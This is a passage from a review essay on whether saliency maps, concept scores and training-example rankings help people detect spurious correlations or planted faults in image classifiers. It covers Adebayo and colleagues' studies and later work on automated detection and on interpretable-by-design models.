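Participants firmly rejected the model with random labels, the one with a random top layer, and the one that had to classify breeds it had never learned. For all three, they mostly cited the wrong predictions as their reason and seldom cited the maps. The authors concluded that people rely mainly on the predicted labels. They added that the task may explain this, since many people can recognize a pug, and that it is unclear what would happen with images participants couldn't judge for themselves. A reviewer pointed out that participants could choose only one reason, so anyone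 who had used both the labels and the maps would probably have picked the labels, which are more obvious.

The spurious model's test pictures had the same scenery as its training pictures, so its labels should have looked right. Even so, most participants said that the map had highlighted an unexpected part of the image. With gradient maps, the mean rating was 3.88 for the normal model and 2.35 for the spurious one. With SmoothGrad, the means were 3.77 and 1.98. The abstract's statement that participants "fail to identify defective models using attributions" therefore seems too harsh for these two methods, although some participants still recommended the spurious model. With Integrated Gradients, the spurious model got a slightly higher mean than the normal one, 3.05 against 2.81.

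It is hard to tell how much of the drop the maps caused, because no group saw the pictures and labels without maps. A pug pasted onto a highway may look suspicious even without a map.

Real faults are also harder to come across. Idahl and colleagues object that such studies show people only examples that contain the fault. To create a more natural fault, they removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a set of film reviews. A classifier trained on the rest did no better than chance on test reviews with that word, but these made up less than 3.3% of the test reviews. Someone who inspected four test reviews at random would have at most about a one in eight chance of seeing at least one.

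The NeurIPS meta-review praised the experiments but asked for "more precise characterization and theoretical analysis". The request is fair, because the paper shows which faults appear in the maps but gives a reason only for modified backpropagation.

### Later studies with people

For heat maps over images, later studies mostly agree with the 2020 result, and some are more discouraging. One randomized survey gave hospital clinicians a deliberately biased model. Its maps displayed the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing the maps recovered only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant, Healthcare Dive reports.

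Saliency maps add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps, but the second gain was not significant.

One possible reason is that the maps are inaccurate. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by simulating a classifier whose rule they knew, which let them make perfectly accurate maps. The classifier sorted curves into two classes by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a heat map highlighted that stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, 200 participants predicted the class of new curves. Those with perfect maps were right 69%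 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score fell to 54% when only 70% of the highlighted area was correct. Accurate maps therefore helped, but even with perfect ones, many people stayed near chance, and only 14 of 51 could state the classifier's rule.

Another possibility is that the maps hold little information about errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this without human readers. They trained two networks on X-rays from one hospital, tried them at hospitals in the United States and Vietnam, and measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. Adding this measure to the network's confidence never improved error detection by more than 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The GradCAM maps had passed the randomization test, so they depended on what the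 networks had learned. A radiologist might see more in a map than one number captures, but the result suggests that implausible maps are unlikely to reveal errors.

Attributions do better when the features have names. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, ran studies with 818 non-experts on models that approve or refuse loans. Explicit attribution values helped people understand the models and, to a small degree, notice bias. A plausible reason for the difference from images is that a bar labelled "age" identifies the feature the model used, whereas a bright patch on a dog could refer to its ear, its fur or the outline against the grass.

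Attributions to named features also help AI agents somewhat. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 language models to follow hidden decision rules over ten named fields and had agents predict the models' answers. Gradient-based attributions raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points when the model gave no explanation of its own or a false one. When the model explained its rule honestly, reading that explanation worked at least as well.

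More explanation can also make people less critical of a model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. Participants who saw the most background detail, all of it accurate but irrelevant to fairness, followed the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. They also reported problems with race or gender less often than the group that saw the least detail. The researchers deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have revealed that the model relied on race and gender, so the study is evidence against adding irrelevant detail rather than against attributions.

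People may also do better when they can act on an explanation. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), participants saw attributions for a vision model and could strengthen or weaken its internal components. All of them corrected both faults, a gender bias and a vulnerability to misleading text in the picture. One participant corrected the text vulnerability on the fourth attempt without recognizing what it was, so the ability to experiment may have mattered more than the attributions.

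In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a repair test for explanation methods. They adapt the 2020 approach to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. A coding agent would receive a broken program and an explanation method, and would be scored on how well the program performs after the repair. Another coding agent would attempt the same repair without any explanation, a comparison that the 2020 user study lacked. They have published the design but no results so far.

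## Can explanations reveal a spurious signal that nobody suspects?

In the experiment with birds and dogs, Adebayo and his colleagues had chosen the backgrounds themselves, so they knew what a good saliency map should highlight. Someone who receives a finished model usually doesn't know this. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who takes over a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays just before a hospital starts using it. The network relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays, but the engineer doesn't know that. Adebayo and his colleagues wanted to know whether post hoc explanations could help her find out.

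Researchers had earlier used LIME to show that a network recognized wolves by the snow behind them, but in several user studies people struggled to catch faults of this kind. Adebayo and his co-authors attribute these mixed results to what the user knows beforehand. In the successful demonstrations, the researchers often knew of the signal or suspected it, so they could choose pictures that contained it and ask for an explanation of the right class, while an engineer who didn't suspect the signal would have to do both by luck.

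### Models with a planted fault

To test this, the researchers needed models that certainly relied on a particular signal. They added the signal to the training pictures of only one class, the aligned class. In a task that involved sorting X-rays of children's hands into five age groups, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the pre-puberty pictures. In other versions they used a striped pattern or blurred the background. They call the blur "non-visible" because a viewer would hardly notice it. They did the same with knee X-rays and with photographs of ten dog breeds. For each condition, they trained five networks from different random starts.

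They then measured how strongly each network relied on the signal. Write f(x) for the class that the network predicts for picture x, and j for the aligned class:

spurious score = P( f(x + signal) = j | f(x) ≠ j )

To score a network, Adebayo and his colleagues took clean pictures that it did not assign to the class aligned with the signal, added the signal, and measured the fraction that switched to that class. For example, if adding the tag changes the network's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 out of 100 X-rays of teenagers, the score is 0.90. They classed a network as spurious if it scored above 0.85 for any of the signals. A normal network had to score below 0.1 for all three signals and every class, though it could still rely on a shortcut that nobody had planted.

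The score can be computed without an explanation method. An engineer who suspects the tag can paste it onto a few X-rays and see whether the predictions change, which is more direct than studying heat maps. Explanations would be most valuable when nobody suspects a spurious signal.

### What the saliency maps showed

The paper defines three measures for this, all of which use SSIM when the explanation is a saliency map.

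| Measure | Map | Compared with | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious model, tagged picture | Reference with all relevance on the tag | The map shows the fault |
| Cause for concern | Spurious model, clean picture | Normal model, clean picture | The map gives no warning |
| False alarm | Normal model, tagged picture | Spurious model, tagged picture | A sound model seems faulty |

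Cause for concern is meant to capture the engineer's situation, in which she looks only at clean pictures. A variant of the false alarm measure compares the normal model's map with the tag-only reference. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| | Gradient | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.68 |
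| False alarm, tag-only reference | 0.56 | 0.61 |

SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored close to the gradient. Guided Backpropagation highlighted a known tag best, but its maps of clean pictures were similar for spurious and normal models, as one would expect of a method that largely reproduces its input.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can reveal a visible signal if the user knows about it, but not otherwise. The Guided Backpropagation result supports the claim that the methods fail when the user doesn't know, since the spurious and normal models produced similar maps for pictures without a tag (SSIM 0.75). The gradient result does not support it. The SSIM there was 0.37, and the paper classes values between 0.2 and 0.4 as weak similarity, so the two models' maps were clearly different even without a tag. Taken at face value, that difference would warn a user who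 didn't suspect the signal.

Whether it is one depends on how much the maps of two normal models differ. If they also score about 0.37, the difference is ordinary variation between training runs. If they score 0.9, the gradient map contains a strong hint of the fault. The researchers had five networks per condition and could have made this comparison, but neither the paper nor its appendix reports it. The conclusion may still be right in practice, because the engineer has only one model. She can't use even a large difference from a normal model unless she knows what a normal model's map looks like.

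The detection scores have a similar problem. The spurious model's gradient map had an SSIM of 0.65 with the tag-only reference, but the normal model's map scored 0.56, although that model ignores the tag. With the dog photographs, the normal model's map scored higher, 0.76 to 0.71. Adebayo and his coauthors take this as evidence of false alarms, meaning that the methods highlight a tag whether or not the model uses it. But SSIM may be partly responsible for the normal model's high scores, because it treats two dark, even patches as an almost perfect match. The reference is blank nearly everywhere, so a faint map could score well without highlighting the tag. The researchers mention that the maps for the hand X-rays were faint.

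The appendix has a more convincing comparison, which appears to be between the spurious model's maps of the same picture with and without the tag. For the gradient, the SSIM is 0.0013, so adding the tag changed the map almost completely.

Every method failed to detect the blur, even when the researchers knew about it. On the hand X-rays, the known-signal detection score was 0.21 for the gradient and 0.13 for Guided Backpropagation, and no method scored above 0.35 on any of the three tasks.

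### Concepts and training examples

From the user's example pictures of a concept, TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal activations for those pictures from its activations for others, which gives a direction v in the space of activations. The sensitivity of a class score S to the concept is then the slope of S in that direction:

∇S(h) · v

Here h stands for the model's activations for the picture being studied. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the places a doctor would inspect, such as the finger joints and the wrist.

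When the researchers included the tag or the stripe among the concepts, TCAV detected the model's reliance on it, but it missed the blur even when they included it. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but there is good reason to expect little from anatomical scores. TCAV tests each concept separately, and a model can respond to a tag without any change in its sensitivity to the wrist.

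A method called ACE is meant to remove the need for a list of concepts. It cuts pictures into segments and treats each group of similar segments as a concept. The researchers found that the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

For training point ranking they used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test picture would change if one training example had more weight:

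influence = −∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(train)

The gradients of the loss ℓ are taken with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so the researchers computed them on a linear model they had trained to imitate the network.

When the test picture is tagged, a spurious model ranks more tagged training pictures at the top, so the user can see the fault. With clean test pictures, the researchers again found no significant difference between the models. They also measured the share of top-ranked examples that belong to the test picture's own class, which is a common quality check. This share was higher for spurious models. A user could easily conclude that the model had learned the class well, when it had learned the tag that all those pictures share.

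### Two hundred participants

The 2022 user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. They rated a dog-breed classifier on the same five-point scale that the 54 quality testers had used. This time the researchers told only some participants, chosen at random, that the model might rely on spurious signals, and added a control condition in which people saw predictions without explanations.

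| Median rating | Uninformed: normal model | Uninformed: spurious model | Informed: normal model | Informed: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Uninformed participants gave the spurious model a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of them. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective, because 3 is the middle of the scale rather than a rejection. This is a reasonable practical standard, since a company might well release a model that its testers rated 3. But participants rated the normal and spurious models a point apart when they saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations, which they did not do when they saw only predictions. Training point ranking also lowered the normal model's rating, so it seems to have made people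 more cautious in general.

Among the informed participants, only those with TCAV rejected the spurious model. Those with SmoothGrad still gave it a 3, although they knew what kind of fault to look for. The informed participants without explanations preferred the spurious model to the normal one, which makes little sense and suggests that a one-point difference can be noise.

People can discover an unexpected signal under more favourable conditions. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used a network that told huskies from wolves by the background. Participants studied five pictures at a time with the network's answers, half of which were wrong, and had to work out the network's rule for themselves. They then predicted its answers for new pictures without maps. After three rounds, people who had studied GradCAM maps were right 84.1% of the time,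 compared with 78.0% for SmoothGrad and 62.9% for people who had seen no maps.

The background was in every picture, though, and the wrong answers made the rule easier to guess. The cause-for-concern measure, by contrast, is calculated as if the user never sees a picture with the signal. The engineer's situation is probably in between. If many of the hospital's X-rays carry the tag, she will come across some without looking for it, and a map might draw her attention to it. She probably won't see any if few X-rays are tagged.

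Colin and colleagues asked participants to predict the outputs of a network that often confused two species of fox, and none of the six explanation methods helped. They suggest that heat maps show which parts of an image influenced the network but not which features in those parts mattered. Across their three tasks, the maps were less useful the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The same limitation could apply to a blurred background, because a map that highlights the background does not show that the network is relying on the blur.

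### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) answered Adebayo's paper with *Explainer Divergence Scores*, whose subtitle claims that some post hoc explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown spurious correlations. They replaced the human viewer with a classifier that sees an explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal network. For an ideal classifier, the loss in bits would be

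loss = 1 − D(spurious explanations, normal explanations)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that never overlap. This would put heat maps, concepts and training examples on a single scale. Since their trained classifiers fell short of the ideal, they report accuracy instead, with 50% for guessing.

For each signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognize shapes. They trained their classifier on the explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each. With Integrated Gradients maps of simple flat shapes, it was right 72% of the time for noise, 80% for the square and 83% for the stripe. With rendered three-dimensional scenes, it was right 99 to 100% of the time, even for clean pictures from classes that had nothing to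 do with the signal. They could see nothing in those maps that would have alerted a person to the fault.

So the maps can contain evidence of a spurious signal even when the signal isn't in the picture, but this doesn't help the engineer. The classifier had learned from labelled maps of networks that relied on the signal it was meant to detect. To build one for the hospital tag, the engineer would first have to suspect the tag, then train dozens of networks that rely on it. The experiments don't show whether a classifier trained to detect stripes would also detect a square.

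Cardozo and colleagues also tested Adebayo's measures on artificial heat maps. A perfect explanation scored 0.991 on cause for concern and pure noise scored 0.996, so the measure did not distinguish between them. This result partly depends on how one computes SSIM, because Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity of almost zero between random images. The discrepancy probably comes from the scaling of the maps, since the constants in the SSIM formula dominate when the values are small. Either way, an SSIM score means little without a baseline for the same kind of map.

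### Searching for unknown signals since 2025

Some later studies still test a known signal and draw conclusions about unknown ones. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers planted coughs in the training recordings of an emotion classifier. The explanations located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), and the researchers concluded that the explanations would expose the fault to a developer who didn't know of it. But they tested recordings that contained coughs, and they knew where the coughs were. The explanation for a normal model also gave the cough some importance, which resembles the false alarms with the hospital tag.

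Other researchers have tried to automate the step of guessing what the spurious signal might be. For text classifiers, the method in *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model read batches of training examples without their labels and propose superficial patterns that the task doesn't require. Each proposal comes with short code that checks whether a text has the pattern, so the later tests don't depend on the language model's judgment. This could find a shortcut that no person had suspected, but only if the language model proposes it.

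*SpurLens* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that describe pictures. It uses an object detector to score pictures for cues that tend to accompany a target object. When asked for a detailed description, Qwen2-VL mentioned a target object that wasn't there in 8.8% of the pictures with strong cues, compared with 1.4% of those with weak ones. Because SpurLens relies on an object detector, it can find cues such as a bird feeder but would probably miss a blur.

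Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removes one patch of the image at a time and checks whether the patches that matter most lie inside a box around the object. If they lie outside, the model may be relying on something spurious. The user doesn't have to name the signal but must know where the object is. The method would also miss a spurious feature inside the box.

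In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) train a second model to re-express a network's computation as a set of concepts. They use the weights to measure how strongly each concept feeds into the concept for a class, and count how often the two are active together in pictures of that class from several datasets. A concept is suspicious if the connection is strong but the two are rarely active together. The method picked out graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Earlier researchers had found both through human inspection.

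This comes closer to what the engineer needs, but a concept counts as "causal" if it is strongly connected and often present. If all her X-rays came from the hospital with the tag, the tag could count as causal too, so she would need X-rays from elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that people still have to interpret the concepts and that their graphs don't fully capture causal relations. In a separate experiment, they switched off background concepts in a bird classifier and raised its accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land from 48% to 71%, but they already knew that the background was the problem.

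Someone who has fine-tuned a model can also look at how its weights changed. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the main directions of the change reveal a spurious factor without labels. The guarantee does not hold when the correlation between the factor and the task is natural. A person must still inspect the directions and decide whether they represent something worth removing.

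According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), sparse autoencoders have shown promise in detecting spurious correlations when the spurious feature is simple, but they often fail on data unlike the training data. The paper calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge for current interpretability methods.

### Adebayo's turn to interpretable models

The 2022 paper ends by calling for what may have to be "a completely different paradigm of methods", and Adebayo has since moved from post hoc explanation to models that are interpretable by construction, at Guide Labs, a company he co-founded and runs. In his essay *Interpretable Intelligence* (2024, revised 2026), he compares post hoc interpretability to reading tea leaves, arguing that ordinary training puts no constraints on how a model organizes its knowledge, so an explanation method has to guess. The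 company's language model, Steerling-8B, breaks each prediction down into contributions from about 33,000 concepts learned from labelled data, about 100,000 discovered in training, and a remainder. Adebayo reports that it performs comparably to models trained on 1.5 to 7 times as much data, and Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability both improve with scale. But self-explaining models can have their own faults. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) describes models that select part of the input as the reason for their prediction, and finds that the selection can introduce spurious correlations even when the training data are clean. Guide Labs says its approach makes it easier to "detect when models latch onto spurious signals". Adebayo's essay gives results for steering the model and reducing harmful outputs,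 but none for finding a planted signal like the hospital tag.
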